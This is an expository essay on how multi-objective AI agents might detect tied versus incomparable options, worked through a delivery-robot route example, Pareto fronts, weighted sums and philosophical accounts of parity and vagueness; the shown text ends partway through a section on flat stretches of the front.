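# Detecting tied and incomparable options in multi-objective agents

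## What ties and incomparable options are

Many artificial agents pursue several objectives. A self-driving car should be safe, comfortable and quick, and a rule for allocating donor livers should save lives without leaving some regions far behind others. Such an agent regularly faces two options of which neither looks better. The options may be tied, meaning equally good, or incomparable, meaning neither better nor equal. It is also possible that one is better, but the agent has too few measurements or too poor a model to tell. A detector is a procedure that finds such pairs and assigns a cause to each, and its report on a pair is called a flag. Detectors are difficult to build because very different causes can produce the same numbers.

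### Scores, dominance and weights

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from more than one kind of reward. An objective is one of the separate quantities that the agent should pursue, each with its own score. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every situation, it gives the probability of each possible action. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the reward at each step as a vector, a list with one number per objective. A policy's vector of returns adds up these rewards over time, shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and averages over chance:

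V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

With two objectives, V is a pair of numbers. For example, a delivery robot might have five possible routes, where each route is a policy with a score for speed and a score for safety. Higher scores are better, the scale has no maximum, and a speed of 0 means that the robot arrives slowly, not that it never arrives. Route A = (8, 3) is fast but not very safe. Route B = (3, 8) is safe but not very fast. Route D = (0, 3.5) is very slow and only a little safer than A. Route E = (8.1, 3.1) is slightly faster and safer than A. Route A′ uses different streets from A but also scores (8, 3).

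One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. E dominates A, and B dominates D, but neither A nor B dominates the other. Because some pairs are like this, vectors of returns give only a partial ordering of policies, as Hayes and colleagues put it. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other available option dominates, so it depends on which options are available. With all five routes open, the front consists of B and E. If road works close E, it consists of A, A′ and B. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies the same definitions to lorries.

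When the front contains several options, the robot needs another way to choose between them. The usual method is scalarisation, which combines each option's scores into one number. The most common form is a weighted sum, with positive weights that add up to 1. If speed has weight w, safety has weight 1 − w. Route A then scores 8w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 5w, and route B scores 8 − 5w.

| Route | (speed, safety) | Weighted score | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
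|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 3) | 3 + 5w | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| A′ | (8, 3) | 3 + 5w | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| B | (3, 8) | 8 − 5w | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| D | (0, 3.5) | 3.5 − 3.5w | 2.1 | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| E | (8.1, 3.1) | 3.1 + 5w | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

The weights rarely have much justification. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) explains that self-driving cars choose a trajectory by minimising a weighted sum of costs. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights represent a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risk. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all expert practitioners choose weights by trial and error, and warns that a small change in them can produce drastically different behaviour. The robot is a mild example, since if only A and B are available, moving w from 0.49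 to 0.51 switches its choice from B to A.

### One pair of scores, two relations

Whether such a switch matters depends on how A and B are actually related, which can be described in terms from preference theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) starts from weak preference: an agent weakly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B for that agent. The agent strictly prefers A to B if it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, and is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other. The completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. "Better" and "equally good" follow the same logic as strict preference and indifference, so the definitions carry over. A and B are tied if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is, in which case completeness fails.

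Economists have relied heavily on the completeness axiom. But John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory on it, thought it "very dubious" whether the idealisation was appropriate, as Cailloux and Destercke (2017) recall in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) traces the alternative to Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. A weighted sum cannot represent incomparable options, because it gives each option one number, and either two numbers are equal or one is larger.

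Suppose first that exactly one weight w is correct for the robot. Routes A and B then tie only if 3 + 5w = 8 − 5w, which means that w is 0.5 and both score 5.5. At that weight, any small improvement to one of them makes it the better route. Route E, which scores 5.6, beats B. If the correct weight is 0.45, B beats A by 5.75 to 5.25.

Now suppose that no single weight is correct, and that the robot's operator accepts any w from 0.4 to 0.6 for trading speed against safety. This set of acceptable weights is the weight range. B leads by 6 to 5 at w = 0.4, and A leads by 6 to 5 at w = 0.6. A and B are incomparable because neither route is better throughout the range, and they score the same at only one weight in it.

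Two options with scores (8, 3) and (3, 8) can be either tied or incomparable, depending on the weights. The scores contain no information about the weights, so a detector that reads only the two score vectors cannot tell a tie from incomparability.

Wang insists that incomparability holds between options, not between objectives, so a trade between speed and safety need not be hard. Routes A and D are an example. Neither dominates the other, because A is eight points faster and D is half a point safer. But A has the higher weighted score at every w above 1/17, or about 0.06. Across the operator's whole weight range, A's score is higher by at least 2.9 points, so the choice is clear even though the operator has not settled on a weight.

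Routes A and A′ score the same at every weighting w, so they tie, provided that only speed and safety matter. That condition does not always hold. Mone and colleagues built a small test world in which a submarine trades treasure against time, and neighbouring policies on the Pareto front commit to opposite halves of the map. If one half were international waters and the other a country's own territory, a user might care a good deal which half the submarine entered, but the scores would not reflect that. Likewise, if A′ passed a school and the operator minded, an objective would be missing from the list and the tie would be false.

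### Parity, and a warning about words

The word "incommensurable" causes a lot of confusion in this literature. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who has shaped much of the debate, writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that philosophers have used it for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Wang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* use it for two options that are not equal and neither of which is better, which is the relation between A and B under the weight range. Chang uses it for options that lack a common unit of measurement, even if one is plainly better. For example, no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement contributes more to a person's well-being.

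Chang also narrows the word "incomparable". Most writers assume that if two things can be compared, either one is better or they are equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang calls this the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it, adding parity as a fourth way for two things to be comparable. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, explains parity through the difference in value between two options, which can have a direction, a size, or both. If A is better than B, the difference points towards A and has some size. If they are equally good, it has no direction and its size is zero. If they are on a par, it has a size but no direction. Her example is a bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, which are delicious in such different ways that neither tastes better, yet they are not equally tasty.

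Chang counts parity as a form of comparability and calls two options "incomparable" only when no comparative relation holds between them. In a wider sense, two options are incomparable whenever neither is better and they are not equal, which includes parity. The wider sense is more useful for a detector because parity and strict incomparability look alike in scores and weights. Other philosophers accept neither parity nor strict incomparability, and attribute such cases to vague language or to hidden facts about which option is better.

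### Noise, ignorance and miscalibration

Routes A and B are hard to rank even when every score is exact. In practice, scores are estimates, and three flaws in estimation can make two options look tied or incomparable when they are not.

Noise is random variation between repeated measurements of the same thing. A robot that follows one route twice meets different traffic and gets different returns. E dominates A, but by only 0.1 on each objective. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1, then after 50 runs of each route, the number that Mone and colleagues sampled per policy, the difference between the two measured averages has a standard error of 0.2, twice the true margin. A's measured speed would then exceed E's about three times in ten. If the errors in speed and safety are independent, the averages would show E ahead on both objectives less than half the time. Reducing the standard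 error to 0.05 would take 800 runs of each route. Human answers also vary. Cailloux and Destercke cite Amos Tversky's observation that people who face the same choice repeatedly often switch between the options without any change of taste.

Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty that more data would remove. It can concern the scores, as when the robot has driven route E only twice. It can also concern the weight, where it is easier to mistake for incomparability. Suppose that one weight is correct and the designer knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. This is the same range as above, and A and B again swap places within it. But they are not incomparable, because one of them is better or they tie, and asking the operator more questions would settle which. Cailloux and Destercke describe this as the contrast between "absence of knowledge" and "knowledge of absence", and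 point out that it affects what data one should collect.

Miscalibration is a mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns to its predictions and how often those predictions are correct. If a model of the operator's preferences assigns "A over D" a probability of only 55 per cent, when such predictions are correct 95 per cent of the time, an easy choice looks like a close one. Overconfidence has the opposite effect and makes close choices hard to detect.

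### Why anyone wants a detector

An agent can choose between options without knowing whether they are tied or incomparable. It can pick the one with the highest weighted sum, or flip a coin if the sums are equal. Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that such agents still face two problems, of which a detector addresses only the first. The Identification Problem is that current agents cannot distinguish an incomparable pair from an equal one or from one with a clear winner. Scalarisation assumes that any two options can be ranked or judged equal, and the Pareto front lists the undominated options without comparing them further. The Resolution Problem is that an agent that had identified a hard choice still could not resolve it, which for Wang means forming a preference through deliberation, without new information. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the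 Free French and staying with his mother, could do that by working out what kind of person to be. A coin flip would have selected an option without giving him a preference. Wang thinks that agents lack the autonomy to revise their own objectives in this way, and is unsure whether anyone should give it to them.

Wang gives three reasons to care about incomparability. The first, the blockage problem, is the most persuasive. Where human values have no fixed exchange rate, no single set of weights is the right one to build into an agent, even if every expert agrees with full certainty on what the values are. The robot's operator may be sure that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable. An agent fixed at 0.5 then treats A and B as a tie, and an agent fixed at 0.55 treats A as better. Both misrepresent the operator's view. Older software has the same problem, but Wang expects it to become more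 prominent with AI agents because they are often more general and work under less direct supervision.

The unreliability problem concerns training data. A record that a person chose A over B doesn't show whether they already preferred A, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it after some thought. The usual question format makes this worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the preference data behind current AI systems generally come from forced choices, in which people must name one option as better and cannot answer that the two are incomparable.

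The untrustworthiness problem is the weakest of the three. People would distrust a student who found Sartre's dilemma easy, and Wang expects them to feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard. That may be true of a system that allocates livers, but it is less obvious for a delivery robot. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary software decide for them without expecting it to find any choice hard.

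Once an agent has flagged a hard choice, Wang sees three ways to handle it: hand it to a person, pick at random, or let the agent resolve it. Handing over every flagged choice would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could make it dangerous, so this option suits slower and rarer decisions. Picking at random between A and A′ loses nothing, but picking at random between A and B leaves to chance how much risk pedestrians bear, which the operator may not want. If a detector wrongly attributes the disagreement over A and B to noise, the operator will order more test runs, but no number of runs will make the weights 0.4 and 0.6 favour the same route.

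## Deciding what a flag should mean

Whether a flag is correct depends on whose view of the options it is meant to describe. Suppose an operator has settled on a weight of exactly 0.55 for speed, which makes route A better than route B by 5.75 to 5.25. The robot may have learned a weight of 0.5 from the operator's past choices, in which case the routes tie in its model. The city council might think that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 strikes a defensible balance between customers' time and pedestrians' safety. If the council is right, A and B are incomparable with respect to those values. An "incomparable" flag would then be correct about the values but wrong about the operator's ranking and the tie in the robot's model.

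### Whose incomparability

The robot's learned preferences are the easiest target to check, because a developer can inspect the model, but they are also the least useful. If the robot has a single set of weights for its objectives, every "incomparable" flag about its own preferences is wrong, even if its operator finds the choice hard.

A flag could also describe how the person the robot acts for compares the options. Wang gives the example of two bundles of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. One shopper may be indifferent between them, while another may find neither bundle better and still deny that they are equal. The correct flag therefore depends on the shopper, and the evidence for it is what that shopper says and chooses.

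Incomparability in the values themselves is the hardest to establish, because there are no known answers to check against and philosophers disagree about the cases. But it matters when other people bear the consequences. An operator who gave speed a weight of 0.95 would clearly prefer A, and pedestrians would have good reason to object. The person served is probably the best target for most detectors, because a tester can ask that person and compare the answer with the flag. The council, or whoever speaks for the people affected, can then limit the weights the operator may use.

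Wang gives three reasons for caring about incomparability, and they also require different kinds of flag. The blockage problem is that no single set of weights is the right one to build in, so flags should depend on the person or the values. The unreliability problem is that a record of choices does not show why people made them, so the training records need flags to keep the agent from learning an arbitrary pick as a preference. The untrustworthiness problem is that people distrust a machine that never finds a choice hard, so addressing it requires only flags that people can see. An agent could meet that last requirement by raising flags at random, which is a reason not to judge a detector by how much people trust it.

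A builder must also decide at which level to look for hard choices. Wang describes a simulation of American liver transplants in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues compared hundreds of allocation policies. One policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Once someone has set the penalty, the policy produces a complete ranking for every liver, so a detector watching individual allocations would never find a hard choice. The hard choice is which policy to adopt, because the policies trade total deaths against differences in access between regions. A self-driving car with a tuned cost function has the same structure.

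### Four accounts of hard choices

Even with the target settled, philosophers disagree about what makes a pair like A and B hard to rank. In the essay collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Andersson and Herlitz call the small improvement argument the most influential case for incomparability. Applied to the routes, it has three premises: neither A nor B is better than the other, E is better than A, and E is not better than B. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. E is better than A but not B, so A and B are not equally good. Any account of such pairs has to explain why all three premises hold or why they only seem to.

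According to **epistemicism**, either one of the routes is better or they tie, but nobody knows which, so people who accept the first premise are mistaking their ignorance for a fact about the routes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one argument for complete comparability, based on logic and language. Of any two people, one is at least as tall as the other, and some philosophers hold that every comparative works this way, including "better".

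The main reply appeals to cases where the chooser cannot be ignorant. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, returns to Chang's example of apple pie and lemon sorbet. A diner has tried both, cares only about taste and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but might still not make it tastier than the sorbet. She is the authority on her own taste, so there seems to be nothing left for her to find out. An epistemicist can answer that tasting two desserts does not reveal exactly how much one enjoys each. That is possible, but it means that people can be wrong about their own enjoyment even when they have just tasted both desserts.

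If epistemicism is true, every hard choice is due to ignorance, and every "incomparable" flag would be false. The detector would still need a way to stop asking questions, because the missing knowledge may be impossible to get in practice. The operator of a robot that keeps collecting data would then pay for it without ever getting an answer.

John Broome defends **vagueness** as the explanation in the first chapter of the Andersson and Herlitz collection. He compares "better" with "redder". Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and bluish purple is definitely not, but some shades in between are borderline. Broome analyses vague words through their sharpenings, the ways of making them precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. For the robot, a sharpening of "better route" fixes one weight between 0.4 and 0.6. On each sharpening A is better, B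 is better or they tie, so one of these definitely holds, but it is indeterminate which.

Broome once based this view on his collapsing principle, which states that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers to take his holidays in a large country but does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, while France may be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large. Applied to France and China, it implies that France is definitely not large. Broome still thinks the principle holds in common cases, but it no longer settles the matter.

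Broome's better argument concerns sequences of choices. Suppose the robot picks B over E. Before it leaves, road works close E, and the robot is offered a switch from B to A and takes it. Neither choice looks wrong alone, since both pairs are hard to rank. But the robot ends up on A when it could have had E, which is faster and safer. B is at least as good as E only if w is 0.49 or less, and A is at least as good as B only if w is 0.5 or more. No weight permits both choices, so on every sharpening at least one was a mistake. If the routes were definitely neither better, worse nor equal, he argues, each choice would be permissible and it would be hard to find any mistake.

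In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang objects to the vagueness view on other grounds. She points out that it is permissible to settle a vague matter by arbitrarily making the concept more precise. On the vagueness view, an operator could declare that "better" means a weight of 0.47 and send the robot along B. Chang denies that it is permissible to settle a hard choice this way, and her denial is plausible when the choice affects how much danger pedestrians face.

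If Broome is right, some borderline cases are closer to having a winner than others, so a detector should report how close each case is instead of giving a yes-or-no flag.

**Permissible orderings** also come in degrees. *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) starts from the preferences it is fitting to have. A is better than B if every permissible ordering ranks A higher, and they are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level. If the permissible orderings disagree, the two are incommensurable, which here means incomparable in the wide sense. The main argument for this account is that it is often permissible to weigh considerations differently, within limits, so more than one ranking is fitting. Each weight in the operator's range gives one permissible ordering.

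The degree is the share of orderings that agree. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 counts equally, A beats B in 50 per cent of cases and E beats B in 55 per cent. A route that scored (8.8, 3.8) would beat B at every weight above 0.42, which is 90 per cent of the range. Hájek and Rabinowicz would call a route with a large enough share "almost better". They warn that this relation, unlike "better", is not transitive. In one of their examples, two-thirds of the orderings rank option 2 above 1, two-thirds rank 3 above 2 and two-thirds rank 4 above 3, yet all of them rank 1 above 4. A detector therefore cannot infer a winner from a chain of "almost better" results.

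Hájek and Rabinowicz developed their degrees to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, a puzzle in population ethics in which some vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but argue that it avoids the conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks. For routes, that objection matters less than another, which is that a defender of vagueness can use the same model with sharpenings in place of permissible orderings. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge this and do not claim to settle the dispute. They add that vagueness and incommensurability can occur together, because it may be vague which orderings are permissible. The operator may be unsure whether the lowest acceptable weight is 0.4 or 0.41, and flags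 that depend on the difference are borderline.

**Parity**, Chang's fourth way for two things to be comparable, rests on her chaining argument. In the robot's case, the argument starts with a version of A slowed to a speed of 3, with its safety score still at 3. This version is comparable with B, because B is as fast and much safer. Chang's premise is that a small change in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Since small increases in speed lead from the slowed version back to A, she would conclude that A and B are comparable too. As neither is better and they are not equal, they are on a par.

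Several philosophers question this argument, which resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to matter, although removing enough of them does. In the robot's case, one small step can change the result. B wins at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 while the slowed route's speed is below about 6.33, but above that speed the winner depends on the weight. Chang could call the slowed routes above this threshold on a par with B, and a critic could use the same scores and weights to call them incomparable with B.

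The distinction matters to Chang because it affects what an agent may do after a flag. She holds that the relation between two options always permits a coin flip when it is uncertain, indeterminate or one of strict incomparability, but never when it is parity. Wang disagrees and thinks a coin flip is entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. A detector that followed Chang's rules would have to separate parity from strict incomparability, which no computation on scores and weights can do.

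The definition from Hájek and Rabinowicz is the most practical of the four for a builder. It makes "incomparable" something a builder can check by testing whether different acceptable weights rank the two options differently. Someone who attributes these cases to vagueness can run the same calculation. Along with the label, the detector should report the share of acceptable weights that ranks each option higher, and people should decide whether the pair is on a par.

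### Six causes and how they respond to tests

A definition does not show what caused a particular flag. The decision theorists Alexis Tsoukiàs and Philippe Vincke traced incomparability to two sources, poor information and inherent conflict. The robot has poor information about route E when it has driven it only twice, and more driving would fix this. The operator's difficulty with A and B is an inherent conflict, which remains even when every score is exact. Some pairs without a clear winner, such as ties, fit neither description. The table lists six causes, with the expected result of four simple tests and a suitable response for each.

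| Cause | Add data | Repeat the question | Improve one option slightly | Change the weights | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie (A and A′) | The gap shrinks towards zero | "Equal" each time | The improved option wins | A and A′ stay tied at every weight | Pick at random |
| Incomparability (A and B) | Exact scores, still no winner | "Neither" each time, if the format allows it | Still no winner | The winner changes within the acceptable range | Ask a person, or pick at random if little is at stake |
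| Noisy returns (A and E) | A winner emerges as the average settles | Results vary from run to run | Noise may hide the improvement | The true winner stays the same, but measured winners may change | Take more measurements |
| Ignorance of the correct weight | A winner or a tie emerges | Nothing changes without new information | The agent may still be unsure | The winner changes, but only one weight is correct | Collect data |
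| Disagreement between people | Each person's view becomes clearer, and the split remains | Each person repeats their own answer | Most people keep their favourite | Each person's weight gives that person's winner | Personalise |
| Miscalibrated or misspecified model | More of the same data may not help | The same error returns | The prediction and the person's answer may differ | No weight may match the person's choices | Recalibrate, or add what the model lacks |

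These expectations are for clean cases, and real answers will be messier. People who find two options incomparable may still answer differently from day to day, and a question format that forces them to choose would make their answers look like noise. Causes can also combine. A and B may be both incomparable and badly measured, so neither route would be better even after the noise was removed.

The small improvement column is less decisive than the philosophical argument suggests, because that argument assumes everyone knows E is better than A. If the robot has to find this out from noisy runs, or if its uncertainty about a route is larger than the improvement, the improved route may show no clear advantage over the other route even when the original pair was tied, so a tie can look like incomparability. It makes sense to add data first and to test improvements only when the measurements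 are precise enough to detect them.

Adding data does not by itself separate the causes either, because the kind of data matters. The designer learns nothing about the operator's weights from more test runs. To tell ignorance of the weight from incomparability, the designer has to ask the operator whether one weight is correct or several are acceptable. Wang draws this distinction when comparing incomparability with robust optimisation, a family of methods for choosing well when some quantity is uncertain. Those methods assume that a correct weight exists but is unknown.

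A detector can easily mistake disagreement between people for a tie. If one operator uses a weight of 0.45 and another uses 0.55, the first prefers B by 5.75 to 5.25 and the second prefers A by the same margin. A model that averages their weights gets 0.5 and reports that A and B are equally good, which neither operator believes. Replacing A with E does not make them agree, since the first operator still prefers B, by 5.75 to 5.35. The detector can identify disagreement as the cause only if its records include who gave each answer.

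A missing objective, like the school on route A′, can also produce a false tie, and more driving will not correct it. Moving A′ away from the school would make the route better in the operator's judgment but change nothing in the model. This kind of mismatch is the best sign that the fault is in the model.

### Responding to a flag

A tie is the simplest case, because the agent can pick at random. But it should first remove every option that another available option beats. Andersson and Herlitz describe a rule from the economist Amartya Sen under which a choice is rational if no alternative is better. With all five routes open, A and B are incomparable, but the robot should not flip a coin between them, because E beats A. It should pick from B and E.

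Random picks can also go wrong in sequence, as Broome's argument showed. A robot that flips a coin between E and B, and then between B and A after E has closed, can end up on A, which is worse than E. The robot can avoid this by drawing one weight at random from the acceptable range and keeping it for the whole job. At any fixed weight, a robot that prefers B to E will also prefer B to A. The designer should record that the weight was drawn at random, or a later model may learn it as if the operator had chosen it deliberately.

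If a flag comes from noise or ignorance, the remedy is more data, provided the likely gain from a better choice justifies collecting it. If people disagree, personalisation works when each person can have a separate decision, as when two warehouse operators give their robots different weights. Patients on a transplant list must share one allocation policy, so their disagreement needs a collective decision. If the model is miscalibrated, someone needs to check its stated probabilities against new answers. If an objective is missing, a developer has to add it, because adjusting the probabilities will not help.

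Incomparability is the hard case, and Chang proposes that a machine should recognise such hard choices, then stop and wait for a person to decide. People already take part in automated decisions in other ways, by launching weapons, cancelling a machine's output or supplying the weights in a program. Chang would leave hard choices to people because, in Chang's view, they call for a commitment that no calculation can supply. On this view, someone who commits to an option by deliberately standing behind some feature of it gains a new reason to choose it.

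Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project led by Chang to turn this idea into software. In recruitment, one of its test areas, the system flags pairs of candidates who present a hard choice, and the hiring committee decides which values matter most. That decision shapes both the outcome and the algorithm's later behaviour. The project also includes a prototype app that checks whether a user's personal dilemma is a hard choice and then helps the user find a commitment that would resolve it. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models. Oxford's description contains no results, so it shows that researchers are trying to build such a detector but not that one works.

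For the delivery robot, a commitment to safety could mean narrowing the weight range to between 0.4 and 0.48. B would then beat A and E at every remaining weight, and the robot would no longer flag those pairs. But as Goodman explains Chang's view, people can also drift into an option, choosing it intentionally without standing behind it. An operator who drifted into B has chosen a route for today without revising the weights. The handover screen should therefore let the operator record whether they committed or drifted. A robot that narrowed the range after every answer would treat drifting as commitment, and would gradually stop flagging choices that its operator still found hard.

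Goodman draws a stronger conclusion from parity than Chang does, namely that AI cannot resolve hard choices and should not try. Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces everything good or bad about an outcome to one number, and one number cannot represent options on a par. Goodman also thinks a machine cannot learn such a number by watching people, because what people value depends partly on commitments they make only when they choose. His example is a hiring algorithm that has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and three conditions behind many of them generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman considers the competing definitions to be on a par, so he thinks only people can commit to one.

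The first part of the argument is sound, but a machine could still detect hard choices by keeping a range of weights and reporting where they rank the options differently. The fairness example also proves less than Goodman wants, because two definitions can conflict even when one is clearly better for a given job. Similarly, A and D conflict on speed and safety, but A wins at every weight the operator accepts. Goodman's case against letting machines resolve hard choices is stronger. He thinks people should decide for themselves what they stand for, and a better detector would not weaken that objection.

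Wang objects to Chang's proposal on practical grounds. He sees a problem with handing a self-driving car's choices to a person, and he expects the same problem in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses, wherever choices come too fast or too often for a person to keep up.

Not every hard choice deserves a person's time. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, is drawn to the view that people may rationally choose any option that is not worse than another, but he then has to explain why choosing between careers can be agonising when choosing between a lemon tart and an eclair is not. If that view is right, a robot can rationally pick at random between B and E, and only the stakes can justify asking the operator. The car's operator can answer the question before the journey. A committee may take several weeks to choose a weight for pedestrian risk, but the car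 can then apply it thousands of times an hour without stopping.

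## Reading the Pareto front

Anyone who builds a detector for a multi-objective agent usually has a Pareto front already, because the training software produces one. Using the front to report a hard choice whenever neither of two routes dominates the other would flag too many choices, because non-dominance is much more common than incomparability and also covers ties and some very easy choices.

### How training produces a front

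The standard method splits one multi-objective problem into many single-objective ones. The designer chooses several sets of weights for the objectives, trains a policy on each weighted sum, and treats the resulting policies as an approximation of the front. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) describes this method and warns that searching the weights exhaustively is impractical. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) instead trains one policy that takes the preference as an input. The aim is a Pareto coverage set, which is a set of policies whose scores together make up the whole front.

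Covering every weighting need not take much more data than covering one. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Yue Wang, 2026) studies how much simulated experience a learner needs before one dataset yields a near-optimal policy for every weighting. The number of objectives, m, affects that amount only through the factor min{S, log(em)}, where S is the number of states and e is about 2.718. Going from one objective to ten multiplies this factor by at most 3.3. A robot with a good simulator could therefore have a policy ready for every weight from 0 to 1 and still have no information about which weights its operator accepts.

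A front built from a list of weights can also be incomplete. Suppose the only available routes are A, B and a middle route with scores (5, 5). The middle route belongs on the front because neither A nor B dominates it. But its weighted score is 5 at every w, and the better of A and B always scores at least 5.5, so no weight selects it. Training at steps of 0.1 would return B for weights up to 0.4, A for weights from 0.6, and either at 0.5. A detector that reads only those results would miss the middle route.

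### Why non-dominance flags too much

A simple calculation shows how quickly non-dominance stops being informative. Suppose two options have independent scores on d objectives, on a continuous scale, so that exact ties have probability zero. The first option is ahead on any one objective with probability 1/2, and ahead on all of them with probability 2^(−d). The same holds for the second option. The chance that neither dominates is therefore

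1 − 2 × 2^(−d) = 1 − 2^(1−d)

This is 50 per cent for two objectives, 75 per cent for three, 94 per cent for five and 99.8 per cent for ten.

Real objectives are rarely independent. If two objectives have normally distributed scores with correlation ρ, the chance that neither of two options dominates the other is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. This chance is one third when ρ is 0.5 and two thirds when ρ is −0.5. Speed and safety are often negatively correlated, so for a delivery robot the chance is likely to be above 50 per cent.

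Chatbots are an example of the opposite case. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) used three public collections of votes in which people compared two chatbots' answers. They treated categories of question, such as code and mathematics, as separate objectives and computed which models were on the front. The last column below gives the average size the front would have if the objectives were independent.

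| Dataset | Objectives | Models | Models on the front | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 5 | 35 | 3 | 21.5 |
| SearchArena | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7.9 |
| VisionArena | 8 | 12 | 3 | 11.6 |

The fronts are much smaller than they would be if scores were independent, presumably because a model that is good at one kind of question tends to be good at others. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, note that criteria usually conflict more when they measure different things, such as accuracy and computing time, than when they all approximate one concept. How often options are flagged therefore depends heavily on which objectives the designer lists. Adding an objective can remove dominance, but it can't create dominance unless two options have identical scores on the existing objectives. For example, E dominates A on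 speed and safety, but it would no longer do so if the designer added scenery as a third objective and A were slightly prettier.

Even with only two objectives, a detector can raise too many flags to handle. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Saerens, Silue et al., 2026) searches a library of 94 million molecules for compounds that resemble a target molecule and score well on a measure of how readily they dissolve in fat. The true front of 52 molecules is a useful shortlist, but it contains 1,326 pairs, and a detector based on non-dominance would flag every pair.

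In many pairs where neither option dominates the other, such as A and D, one option is still clearly better. B dominates D, so D stays off the front while B is open. If road works closed both B and E, D would join A and A′ on the front, and the robot would ask its operator to choose between a fast route and a very slow one that is half a point safer.

The philosopher Wang argues that a choice between two Pareto-optimal options can be easy. In his deliberately absurd example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, since only the second option provides cake, but nobody finds the choice hard. He also argues that the front cannot distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. In his second example, two bundles of fruit are both Pareto optimal because neither has more of both fruits. This is true whether a shopper is indifferent between the bundles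 or finds them incomparable.

Wang concedes that Pareto optimisation is meant to rule out dominated options, not to settle these questions. The liver transplant researchers used it this way before leaving the choice to policymakers. He objects that no later step in the usual process distinguishes ties from incomparability either. He is right about the front, but a detector can still safely use it to discard dominated options before testing anything else, provided the scores are accurate and no objective is missing. An option that dominates another has the higher weighted score at every positive weight, so the two cannot be incomparable, whatever range of weights the operator accepts.

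Some researchers equate incomparability with non-dominance. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, an expert clearly prefers one option only if it is better on every dimension of the expert's own utility. This definition is reasonable if the model learns those dimensions from the expert's comparisons. But if the dimensions are instead the designer's choices, speed and safety, the same definition makes A and D incomparable.

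### Small gaps and flat stretches

Flagging only undominated pairs whose weighted scores are close can miss incomparable options. At w = 0.51, A beats B by 0.1, but at w = 0.4, B beats A by a full point. A threshold of half a point would miss the pair at w = 0.4, although A and B are just as incomparable under the operator's range. A threshold on the gap alone would also flag dominated options, since E dominates A but beats it by only 0.1. A small gap does show that choosing the wrong option would lower the weighted score only slightly, provided the weight is correct.

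People also look at the shape of the front. If it is flat, meaning straight, near the chosen option, the neighbouring options seem equally good. Suppose the middle route scores (5.5, 5.5) instead of (5, 5). A, the middle route and B then lie on one line, because speed and safety add up to 11 for each. At w = 0.5 each route scores half of that, so all three tie. More generally, if each extra point of speed along a straight stretch costs k points of safety, all the options on it tie at

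w = k / (1 + k)

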